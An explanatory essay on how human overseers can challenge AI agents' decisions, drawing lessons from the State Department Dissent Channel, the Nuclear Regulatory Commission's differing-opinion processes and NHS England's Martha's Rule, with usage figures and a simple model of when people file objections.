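# How Human Overseers Can Challenge AI Decisions: Lessons from Institutional Dissent

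## What it means to challenge an AI decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning particular people to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer and milder. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. It is less clear what should happen when an overseer disagrees with the system. Governments, armies, hospitals, courts and central banks have long had ways to object to human decisions, including formal dissent procedures at the US State Department and the US nuclear regulator. Their records give some idea of what to expect when people object to an AI system's decision.

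Suppose a telephone company assigns its overdue accounts to an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. The agent finds three unpaid bills in a customer's record and prepares to cancel his account. The employee supervising the agent looks at the same record and sees that he paid the bills under an old account number. She is an overseer, a person responsible for checking what an AI system does, with some power to object to it or stop it. If she tells someone that this cancellation is wrong and asks them to look again, she has made a challenge, which is a stated objection to a particular decision or action, meant to get someone to reconsider it.

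Her challenge goes through a channel, a fixed route that sets who may file a challenge, who receives it, what they must do and by when. The company might use a reporting channel, which brings objections to leaders who don't have to settle them. The head of customer service, for example, could read her objection and take no further action. Or the company might use a ruling channel and send her objection to a reviewer who must investigate and decide by the next evening. If the company pauses the cancellation in the meantime, that pause is a hold. If a human then keeps the account open against the agent's conclusion, that decision is an override.

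The power to hold a decision is separate from the power to override it. An overseer who can only hold the cancellation may delay it for a day before it goes through anyway. If the overseer can override it but not hold it, the customer may lose his number before the cancellation is overturned.

An overseer also needs more than formal powers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the telephone company, this means that the overseer has a working stop button, can see the payment history, isn't at the end of a double shift, and cares about getting the decision right. Gaube and colleagues warn that without such conditions there is an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

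### Before, during and after the action

An AI decision is easiest to challenge before the action is taken, because there is nothing to undo. Companies can arrange this in two ways. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a required approval as a gate and a right of veto as a switch. With a gate, the agent cannot cancel a customer's account until the overseer signs. With a switch, she has perhaps an hour to object, and the cancellation goes ahead if she does nothing. An older scale of automation places these arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. The difference matters when the overseer is busy, because only the gate protects the customer if she never gets to the case. A gate doesn't prevent careless approval, though, since people can approve by habit, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output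 when other evidence shows it is wrong) makes this more likely.

While an agent is carrying out a decision, the overseer can challenge it by interrupting. To cancel a phone account, for example, an agent may send a notice, disconnect the line, delete the voicemail and pass the debt to a collector. If the overseer stops it after the notice, the company owes the customer only an apology, but once the voicemail is deleted, the messages may be impossible to restore. Some systems act too fast for a human to challenge them in real time. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) gives trading bots and autonomous weapons as examples.

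After the system has acted, a challenge can reverse the decision where possible, compensate for it, or change what the system does next time. Whether the output has taken effect matters more than how much time has passed. If the company collects the day's cancellations and releases them only after an evening check, the reviewer can still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux class this with real-time oversight. In their scheme, a reviewer who reads the logs on Friday, after the lines have been disconnected, is correcting future behaviour.

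People can also control an AI agent by setting limits in advance, such as a rule that it may never cancel an account that received money in the past sixty days. Setting such a rule isn't a challenge, since no particular decision is in dispute, but a run of successful challenges ought to lead to one.

### Who objects

The operator, the overseer at the screen, sees one case at a time and has little time for each. She needs to be able to put the decision on hold and get a quick answer.

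Suppose a data analyst elsewhere in the company notices that the agent misreads the record of every customer whose account number has changed. He objects to the system as a whole, or to the policy of using it for cancellations. He has no button to press, he needs evidence from many cases, and his objection reflects on whoever chose the agent. The customer knows better than anyone whether he paid, but he knows the least about how the agent reached its conclusion and probably won't learn of the cancellation until his phone stops working.

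*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real cases in which people made demands of those who build or run AI systems. Affected individuals mostly filed complaints and lawsuits over losses they had already suffered. Employee and professional groups often objected before any harm had occurred, citing ethics or professional standards. These groups' leverage varied. Protests by Google staff helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI project. In the later Project Nimbus, Google's contract with the Israeli government barred it from withdrawing its services, and the protests had no effect. The study used public sources, so its sample mostly lacks disputes that companies settled privately.

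The same study found that a challenge often starts with one unfair decision and widens to the design behind it. A channel for challenging decisions may not allow for that wider challenge. Moreira and colleagues point out that individual grievances may leave a systemic harm unaddressed unless someone considers them together. The telephone company could restore the account of every customer who complains and report a good record on appeals, while still running an agent that cannot read changed account numbers.

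### Four questions for every channel

Any channel can be judged by how often people use it, what happens to those who do, whether decisions change as a result, and whether it exists mainly for show, though none of these is easy to measure.

Uptake is how often people use a channel, ideally compared with how often they had cause to, though the second number is usually missing. Without it, twelve challenges against 50,000 cancellations could mean that the agent is nearly always right, that staff are content to trust it, or that they are afraid to challenge it. The largest body of evidence comes from corporate whistleblowing. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. In a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*, it found that more active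 use went with fewer material lawsuits and smaller settlements, and that firms with weaker governance and internal controls were less likely to use their systems actively. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), by the same two economists, had already argued that a high volume of reports reflects a management trying to deal with problems early. The link between reports and lawsuits is a correlation, and well-run firms might have more of the first and fewer of the second for other reasons, but it is still a good reason not to take a lack of reports as a good sign.

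Retaliation is harm done to a person because they objected, from a worse appraisal to dismissal. It is hard to prove that the objection was the cause. A manager who marks down an overseer for objecting will write that she is slow or hard to work with, and she may be both. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026), a mathematical model of reporting in Britain's National Health Service, describes a harder case, in which colleagues build up a file of complaints about the person who reported, and management can then reject the report on the grounds that the person lacks credibility. A count of zero retaliation cases can also mislead, because nobody suffers for objecting where everyone is too frightened to object.

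The obvious measure of how challenges affect decisions is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed challenges that end with the decision changed, but it depends heavily on who files. The rate will be high even under a hostile reviewer if only people with overwhelming evidence file, and low even under a fair one if everybody files about everything. Case records may not help much either. Ercole notes that a file marked "unsubstantiated" does not show whether someone investigated and found nothing or nobody investigated at all. In the model, each new manager who inherits such files takes them as evidence that reports from this workplace are unreliable, and becomes more likely to dismiss the next one.

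Symbolic use means keeping a channel for the impression it gives while decisions go on as before. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic sociological account of why organisations do this. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations have many offices, programmes and procedures that do not seem to steer the work because societies come to regard certain structures as things any proper organisation has. Adopting these structures brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not it makes the organisation more efficient. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and following them closely would disrupt the work or expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore decouple the structure from the activity. They keep the office and its procedures, let daily work proceed independently of them, and turn inspection into a ceremony. They also neglect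 performance data. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

A company can treat AI oversight in the same way. It can appoint overseers because the law requires them, publish a challenge form, and never check whether any challenge has kept an account open. This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan emphasise good faith, in which staff and outsiders assume that the structure works and tactfully avoid looking too closely. This avoidance also makes symbolic use hard to measure, because the organisations with the least effective channels have the least reason to collect figures that would expose them. Their essay offers a theory with illustrations, so it does not show how common the problem is.

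A company can seek legitimacy in good faith. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that public acceptance of AI decisions depends partly on credible, impartial review and remedies that work. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about online content, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but on Abiri's account it cannot justify the company's holding that much power over public speech. A channel for challenging decisions can therefore improve both the decisions and the company's image, so evidence that it helps the image doesn't settle whether the decisions improved.

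### When a person files

Much of this depends on a private calculation by the person who has noticed something wrong. In simple form, a person files a challenge when

q × B > c + r × R

Here q is the chance that the challenge changes the decision, B is the value of that change to the challenger, c is the effort of filing, r is the chance of retaliation and R is the harm retaliation would do to the challenger. B, c and R can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all three. If an overseer puts q at 0.1, B at 100, c at 2, r at 0.2 and R at 50, her expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and her expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, so she does not challenge the decision.

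| Change to the starting case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does she file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | No |
| Double the chance of success (q = 0.2) | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Halve the chance of retaliation (r = 0.1) | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Halve the effort (c = 1) | 10 | 11 | No |
| Remove all effort (c = 0) | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Remove retaliation, but make success very unlikely (r = 0, q = 0.01) | 1 | 2 | No |

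With these numbers, even a form that takes no effort achieves nothing. Complete protection from retaliation also fails if the channel almost never changes anything. B is the overseer's own valuation, so the customer's loss counts only as far as she cares about it, and he may care far more about his phone line than she does.

Ercole derives a similar condition. In that model, management punishes every report it rejects, so r is 1 − q, and a person reports only if q exceeds (R + c) / (B + R). With the same values for B, c and R, the threshold is 52/150, or about 35%, compared with 12% in the simpler version. Lowering the punishment in this model brings in more reports, which can make protection look more effective than it is. It gives neither colleagues nor managers a new reason to back those reports, so the number that management upholds may stay the same.

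Workplace research supports both halves of the condition and suggests that they work somewhat separately. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies and found that speaking up and staying silent are only weakly related, with an average correlation of −0.15. Believing that one can have an impact was more closely tied to speaking up, while feeling safe was more closely tied to not holding back. An article in *The Bridge*, published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, cites some evidence that more people stay silent because speaking up seems pointless than because they are afraid. That would make q the first thing to fix in many places.

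People do not always weigh the risks and benefits of speaking up. In the review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), Morrison argues that much silence is automatic. People learn early that contradicting a superior is dangerous, and they can stay silent by reflex even when their manager is approachable. Even if a company makes speaking up safer and more worthwhile, its employees might still say nothing for some time.

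### What carries over from institutions to AI

The overseer is still an employee with a workload, a manager and a view about whether objecting is worthwhile, so the filing condition should apply to her much as it does to a nurse or a diplomat. But an AI agent has no career that could suffer when someone overrules it, so objecting to its decision may be less awkward than telling a colleague that he is wrong.

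The organisation running the agent has interests to protect: money already spent, targets, legal liability, and the reputations of managers who backed the purchase. Pi and colleagues found that organisations tend to resist challenges over AI, and sorted the tactics into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may challenge, defending the system as the right choice, withholding information, and making small or slow concessions. Some of these tactics shift blame to the machine. When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had misled him, the airline replied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Evidence about how human institutions treat objectors is relevant here because the objections still go to people.

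The comparison is weakest on speed and volume. A committee might take twenty decisions a month, and a dissenting member can read the papers for each. Suppose the telephone company's agent takes 5,000 decisions a day. At two minutes each, one overseer can review 240 in eight hours, leaving 4,760 unseen. The stakes in each case are also smaller. If B is 5 and c is still 2, then even with no retaliation she needs a better than 40% chance of success for a challenge to be worthwhile. In routine AI oversight, more people may stay silent because of the effort than out of fear, and the institutional record is less useful on that problem. Baum and Laux suggest that the speed, opacity and scale of agents may make oversight ineffective if it reacts to decisions one at a time, while limits that people set in advance remain workable.

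A high volume of decisions can also help the challenger. An agent that misreads one changed account number will probably misread the next thousand in the same way, so an objection that gets the underlying rule corrected can protect a thousand accounts rather than one.

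## Formal dissent channels in government

The US State Department and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, have let staff formally object to official positions for more than forty years. A diplomat who uses the State Department's Dissent Channel can expect senior officials to receive the objection and someone to reply, but not a ruling on it. An engineer who files a differing professional opinion at the NRC can expect colleagues to investigate it and a manager to rule on it.

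*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared channels of both kinds at six federal agencies. It found that staff seldom use most of them, and that ruling channels are much more likely to lead to identifiable changes. This may be partly because agencies have set up ruling channels mostly for technical disputes. Engineers can test whether a reactor part is safe, but nobody can run a test to decide whether the US should intervene in Syria. An objection to an AI system's decision could be of either sort. Whether a customer has paid his phone bill is a question of fact, but whether the company should let an AI agent cancel accounts at all is closer to a dispute over foreign policy.

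### From a diplomat's desk to the Secretary of State

The State Department set up its dissent channel during the Vietnam War. In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon called a senior official and demanded that he fire the signers, but the official did not. In February 1971 the department declared that officers could submit a dissenting statement without fear of penalty. It did not say who should receive the statement, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel* by Berndt, a department historian, and Holzer, a diplomat who used to oversee the channel.

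Staff at the US consulate in Dhaka soon used the new rule to send a telegram urging the US government to act against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh, but the government kept its policy. That November the department issued filing instructions, and the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, complained that they did not require anyone to act on a dissent. The Open Forum wanted an office that would pass each message to senior officials and respond to the recommendations in it. In April 1972 the department gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the Secretary.

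The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, sets out each step of filing a dissent. The filer must be a US citizen employed by the department or a sister agency such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Contractors, retirees and foreign nationals cannot file. The bar on foreign nationals matters because embassies hire many people locally. The Congressional Research Service counted 50,400 locally employed staff, against 25,000 members of the Foreign Service and Civil Service, in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017). The objection must concern a substantive matter of foreign policy, and the filer should first have exhausted the ordinary ways of raising it.

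The filer writes a telegram or memo and does not need anyone to approve its content. An ambassador must promptly forward a message from embassy staff, even if he thinks it is wrong. The Policy Planning Staff can reject messages that fall outside the rules. It copies the rest to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledges receipt within two working days, and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The chair of the Open Forum checks the reply before it goes out. The 1998 rules provide no appeal and do not require anyone to investigate the objection or reconsider the policy.

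The filer is thus owed only a reply, and Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that replies commonly avoid the merits of the dissent. Several former diplomats told them that recent replies may just restate the administration's position. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with twenty years' service, used the channel around 2008 to challenge the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq. He remembers hearing that his message came up at a National Security Council meeting, but he does not recall a formal reply. Long afterwards, staff told him informally that the memo had merit, though not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

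### How often diplomats dissent

Use has been low throughout. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. In *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984), the journalist Kai Bird reported 123 messages by November 1984, a slightly higher early rate of between nine and ten a year.

Use of the channel peaked in 1977, the first year of the Carter administration. Bird gives 28 messages for that year, The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, gives 30, and Berndt and Holzer give 33. As many as a dozen, more than a third of the total, came from Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne who turned to the channel when his embassy stopped forwarding his reports. Even so, diplomats sent 75 messages in Carter's four years and only 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the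 first Bush.

The Foreign Service Journal also published yearly counts for 1994 to 2010:

| Years | Messages in each year |
|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | 9, 6, 6, 9, 8, 5 |
| 2000–2005 | 2, 11, 1, 7, 6, 6 |
| 2006–2010 | 4, 4, 1, 7, 14 |

These add up to 106 messages in seventeen years, or about six a year. A rule change may explain some of the decline. About 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general matters such as housing allowances, and in April 1998 the department restricted the channel to substantive foreign policy. Diplomats sent an average of 7.5 messages a year from 1994 to 1997 and 5.7 from 1999 to 2010. If a quarter of the messages from 1994 to 1997 were on general matters, the new rule alone would have cut the average to about 5.6.

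With 25,000 eligible employees at the department, nine messages a year is about one for every 2,800 people, though nobody knows how many of them had cause to file. Bird asked officials why there had been only five messages in 1983. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service, thought the decline might be a sign of success, since diplomats had other ways to express alternative views. John Reinertson, a former chair of the Open Forum, blamed fear of retribution. Under Secretary Michael Armacost said he did not know whether the cause was orthodoxy or fear.

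A count of messages also does not show how diplomats' use of the channel has changed. The best-known recent dissents are single messages with many signatures, whereas Purcell sent many messages on his own. Fifty-one diplomats signed a cable on Syria in 2016, and about 1,000 signed one in 2017 against President Trump's first ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries.

### Influence or containment

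Berndt and Holzer say that dissent messages have led officials to include dissenters' arguments in policy discussions, start reviews and change timetables. They also argue that some messages that failed at the time influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. The recent messages are still secret, so outsiders can't check these claims against examples.

The successes that outsiders can check are mostly small. After dozens of interviews, Bird listed a number of dissents and found that one had changed policy. It had warned of danger to American travellers on the Pan American Highway in Panama, and the government put up warning signs. A 1984 cable from Geneva led to a compromise that let the US ambassador to the United Nations make exceptions to a ban on supporting new UN spending. Under Carter, a cable against giving Cambodia's UN seat to the Khmer Rouge briefly persuaded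 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, until officials in his Far East bureau changed his mind.

In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes objected that overlapping offices were confusing US policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to an award citation, his message led State Department leaders to reassess their approach. The Obama administration reportedly planned to dismantle one of the offices he had criticised, and the Trump administration closed it.

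The largest claim for the channel's influence concerns Bosnia. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 1992 dissent message "has been credited" as an impetus to the Dayton accords, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, but does not say by whom. Other events in those three years could account for the change in US policy. The message also leaked, so any influence it had may have come through the press and Congress, in which case it is better evidence for public protest than for the channel.

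The two mass dissents of 2016 and 2017 also leaked, and neither appears to have changed policy. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the people who wrote the Syria dissent to discuss their concerns, and press reports described him as sympathetic. The White House responded to the travel ban cable by telling staff who disagreed to support the policy or leave.

Hannah Gurman, who wrote *The Dissent Papers*, a book about dissenting diplomats, sees this lack of effect differently. She argues that the channel let the department formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat posed by internal dissenters", which was that they would repudiate the administration in public (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2017). The 2011 article in The Foreign Service Journal makes the same case and adds that the channel was a form of public relations. According to the article, the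 Nixon administration told reporters that ordinary diplomats would gain influence over policy, and later administrations used the channel to look open to criticism. The channel had little effect on foreign policy, but it quelled dissent in a way the public could support.

The early record fits this argument well. William Macomber, who ran the reforms, said that the right of dissent was very important and that "we want to keep it in the house". In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who led the department's work on Cyprus, filed a dissent about the crisis there and waited four months for a response. When a House committee subpoenaed his memo the next year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept an "amalgamation" of several documents instead. Boyatt said that staff had cut his memo into pieces and mixed them with other text to disguise it. The department published the original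 more than thirty years later, and only after losing a lawsuit.

Members of the Open Forum made a similar complaint in 1984, writing that colleagues saw the channel as a way to "vent bottled-up pressures" and that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary ever saw the messages.

But secrecy can serve purposes besides containment. Berndt and Holzer argue that diplomats write more candidly when they expect a message to stay private, and that a leak can turn it into a political weapon. Boyatt chose not to give his memo to Congress or the press because he thought it would make managers hostile to later dissenters, though he wrote that the decision had haunted him.

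The low rate of policy change isn't conclusive either. Leaders who read every dissent with an open mind would still reject most of them, since dissenters usually challenge policies that many officials have already argued over. Better evidence would be whether leaders read the messages and answer the arguments, which seems to have depended on the Secretary. Antony Blinken, for example, said in 2021 that he was reading and responding to every dissent. Gurman's argument is strong on the channel's origins and first few years, but harder to apply to Secretaries who met dissenters or nearly adopted their advice.

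The channel has also become much worse at keeping dissent private. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, diplomats wrote two messages objecting to the department's response. According to The Foreign Service Journal's *AFSA on Dissent* (2021), the press published both in full before anyone had submitted them. A message is hard to keep private while hundreds of people are signing it, and some signers may not want to.

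### The Dissent Channel in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, ten officers from USAID and the State Department submitted a dissent against the dismantling of USAID and the end of foreign aid programmes. More than 700 people signed it, according to The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable*, but the administration still dismantled the agency.

The diplomats' association later gave the ten an award for constructive dissent. In its account of the award, The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting inquiries from Congress and closer scrutiny of the cuts. Two of the ten were less positive. Eric Burkett said he was proud to have taken a stand "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been", and Andrea Capellán said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed. If Capellán's account is correct, the denial is a worse result than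 a reply that avoids the merits, because the one thing a reporting channel is supposed to guarantee is that leaders will know about the objection.

The channel is still in the State Department's manual, where *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter revised in April, says that staff may use it without fear of pressure or penalty. But new employees may not hear about it. Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that orientation training no longer mentions it. A procedure that stays in the manual while managers stop telling recruits about it would be a good example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

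### How the nuclear regulator reaches a ruling

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. Any employee or contractor may use it to dispute a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted. The filer emails the objection to a programme manager, who checks that the position is final and that the filer has tried to settle the matter informally or explained why not. A filer who wants to stay anonymous can work through a surrogate, who relays questions and answers.

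The programme manager then arranges a panel of at least three people. Members should have relevant expertise and, where feasible, come from outside the chains of command of everyone involved. The filer can supply a list of names, and one member is supposed to come from it, so that the panel includes someone the filer trusts and managers can't as easily choose only people who share their view.

Before it investigates, the NRC panel writes a summary of the issues, and all parties sign off on it. The panel then has to address the issues as the filer agreed to them, whereas a State Department official can answer a diplomat's dissent by restating the policy. An AI overseer would benefit from the same protection. If she objects that an agent has misread a changed account number, a reviewer should not be able to dismiss her objection by confirming that the agent followed the cancellation policy.

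The panel can examine internal documents and interview staff. It sends its report to the filer and to the decision-maker, usually an office director or regional administrator, who may consult further before issuing a written decision. The filer can appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official. The executive director follows no set procedure, and the resulting decision is final. Once the case closes, the filer can ask the agency to publish the file, with or without the filer's name. Management decides whether to release it and what to remove.

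In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the Non-Concurrence Process for objections to decisions that are not yet final. An employee who helped write or review a document can formally refuse to agree to it when it comes up for approval. The employee gets at least one meeting and regular updates, helps write the statement of issues, and can ask for a written evaluation.

A non-concurrence usually delays a document. However, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC's Office of Enforcement, notes that a manager with a "compelling reason" can sign before the evaluation is complete. Harrison recommended that managers consult the head of that office, which runs both processes, before doing so.

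| | Dissent Channel | Differing Professional Opinion | Non-Concurrence Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | US citizen employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who worked on the document |
| What they may dispute | Foreign policy | Positions already adopted | Documents not yet final |
| Who receives it | Policy Planning Staff | Office director or regional administrator | Usually a senior executive |
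| What must follow | A reply | Panel report and written decision | Meeting and evaluation |
| Appeal | None | Yes, for employees | Only on whether the objection was eligible |
| Average use per year | Almost 9 (1972–2017) | About 3 (2010–2018) | Almost 15 (2010–2018) |

### What NRC objections have changed

NRC staff filed about 18 objections a year through the two processes combined from 2010 to 2018, while the agency made thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach suggest that staff use non-concurrence more because it is simpler and concerns proposals, which managers can still revise. Many other disagreements end in ordinary conversation. Harrison's interviewees agreed that nobody can measure how many, and that the number of formal filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

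Those who do file have had some success. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that it is not uncommon for an objection to lead to a changed policy, a clearer explanation of a policy or a commendation for the filer. In 2018, an employee disputed the agency's response to the nuclear industry's trade association about how companies could test a new kind of accident-tolerant fuel in reactors. The agency rejected his objection, and he appealed. In March 2019, the executive director for operations wrote that the employee's willingness to take part had led or would lead to several important changes to the agency's processes.

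The fuel case shows why an appeal is worth having, since the agency's first answer would otherwise have stood. The director said the appeal also benefited the agency's processes, so a channel's reversal rate can miss part of its effect.

Most rulings on differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a recommended 120. Filers did not seem to mind much, as 89% of those who answered a 2013 survey said the panel had reviewed the issues in a timely way. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, comments and earlier assessments, and found that filers mainly worried about whether the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases mainly worried about how much staff time they took. Harrison called this split the project's biggest challenge.

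The agency had much better evidence about the managers' concern, which was delay, because its tracking systems recorded how long cases took. These records confirmed the complaints about delay, but the systems held no data that could confirm or refute the other complaints, such as doubts about the quality or independence of reviews.

Harrison's interviewees, who included the agency's senior managers, also largely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision. They valued staff being able to express a differing view and get a formal response for its own sake. This is a reasonable belief about fairness, but it can also be read as an admission that the processes serve a symbolic purpose, and an agency that holds it has less reason to find out whether its reviews reach the right answers. However, the same review also considered results. It listed two failures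 that the agency had to avoid: someone with a sound objection stays silent, or files it and the process fails to change the decision.

### Faster rulings from March 2026

In March 2026 the NRC revised both processes to make them much faster. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days and that the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, to between 11 and 21.

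The NRC plans to save time in three ways. Staff will use a screening tool to rank each objection by its significance for safety, and the agency will spend more effort on those that rank higher. Staff will check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue and, if it has, won't review it again. The people assigned to a case will work on nothing else until it is finished, whereas in the past they fitted it around their normal jobs.

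Part of the pressure came from outside the agency. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress had directed the NRC to keep the effect of a differing opinion on its decisions and schedules in proportion to the opinion's significance for safety. The president had also called for a more efficient agency in an executive order. Mike King, the executive director for operations, gave Nuclear News the agency's own reasons. He said its record on timeliness was poor, many of the objections were "not all that safety significant", and spending years on an unimportant issue made no sense. He also said the reviews would be as thorough as before.

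There is a good case for reviewing dissent quickly. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted, so if the filer is right about a danger, every month of review can prolong it. Delay can also make managers resent objections. Any organisation that receives many objections also has to decide which deserve the most attention, as would a company overseeing thousands of AI decisions a day.

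Whether King is right about thoroughness depends on how much of the old 135 days reviewers spent on the case. If they worked on it one day a week, it took 27 days of work, and someone with no other duties could do most of that in 21 days but less than half in 11. A full-time reviewer can match the old amount of work in 21 days only if reviewers used to spend no more than about 16% of their time on the case (21/135), and in 11 days only if they spent no more than about 8%. Some parts of the job, such as interviews and getting everyone to agree on the issues, also depend on other people's time.

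The evidence so far is thin. King said that the agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days, about 87% faster than before. Neither case tested the timetable for differing professional opinions, which have traditionally needed a full panel. The figures also measure only how long the reviews took, not whether the reviewers missed anything.

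The safety screen has a more basic problem, because staff have to judge how serious an issue is before anyone has fully investigated it. Suppose an inspector thinks a cracked weld could cause an accident and her supervisor thinks it is harmless. If the screeners accept the supervisor's view, the objection will get a brief review, and the agency could miss the danger because it had assumed there wasn't one.

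In 2020, when the NRC was considering smaller panels and letting managers skip the panel in some cases, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach also warned that faster reviews could be less thorough or less consistent, and that staff might see them that way even if they were not. They cited a 2018 survey in which most filers cared more about whether the processes worked than how quickly they ran.

Harrison found that people seemed less willing to object when they thought the processes were ineffective. If staff come to regard the new reviews as superficial, some will stop filing, and the agency may not notice. King told Nuclear News that staff now use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, down from about 18 in the years to 2018. The decline could mean that the NRC is settling more disagreements informally, or that more staff have decided that objecting is not worth the trouble.

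## Urgent second opinions and the power to halt

The nuclear regulator's reviews take days or weeks even on its new timetable. That is too slow for someone who sees a patient getting worse or a faulty car moving down a production line. Hospitals, factories and space agencies have built faster channels that either bring in a fresh reviewer or stop the work.

### Who can call under Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after falling off her bike, injuring her pancreas and developing sepsis in hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for a way for families to get help when the treating team does not respond, and in 2024 NHS England began introducing one, called Martha's Rule, at 143 hospital sites.

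Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives and carers can also call for a rapid review at any hour if they think the patient is deteriorating and the treating team isn't responding. Staff can do the same when their own colleagues aren't responding. The call usually goes to the hospital's critical care outreach team, which looks after ward patients at risk of becoming critically ill.

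NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, a set of core standards for hospitals, says the reviewer must not be directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. Otherwise, a doctor who had decided a child was stable would be reviewing his own decision, and a nurse who disagreed would have to persuade her superior. The reviewer must also have the skills to assess the patient or quickly find someone who does, and the hospital must tell the caller the outcome. The standards do not specify whose judgment prevails if the reviewer and the treating team disagree.

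*Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026) reviews 35 studies of 22 such hospital systems around the world. Some let families call a team outside the ward directly, while others have them tell the ward staff, who are supposed to call on their behalf. Families find it less confrontational to go through the staff, but their message can then get lost in a handover or stall because a nurse doesn't want to contradict a doctor. Direct calls are meant to avoid these problems.

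### What the first 13,481 calls led to

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the number of calls from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Caller | Calls | Share of all calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 72% | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 14% | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 14% | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 100% | 32% |

Staff were much more likely than families to call about acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health, which is unsurprising because trained people are better at spotting it. More surprisingly, staff needed a special route almost 2,000 times to get a colleague's patient reviewed. Martha's parents took the staff calls as evidence that patients' care suffers daily because of rank, bad communication and doctors who dislike being questioned.

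Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England classes as a transfer of care and 1,930 to another change in treatment. In the other 1,832, the reviewer gave advice but changed nothing. The reversal rate was therefore about 58% for deterioration calls, or 19% if the total includes every call.

Only 200 of the 574 transfers were to intensive care or high-dependency units. Another 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to a specialist ward, 55 were to specialist hospitals or centres, 38 were to an enhanced level of care, and hospitals recorded the remaining 78 as "other". NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*, a press release with figures to February 2026, described 524 transfers as "potentially life-saving interventions". That is a generous description of a specialist referral. The 1,930 other changes include 34 operations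 and other procedures, but also 444 scans, blood tests and other investigations, some of which presumably found nothing.

Most calls were not about acute deterioration. Hospitals classed 3,340 of these as other clinical concerns, such as delayed tests or medication problems, and 3,360 as communication failures, including those about plans to send the patient home.

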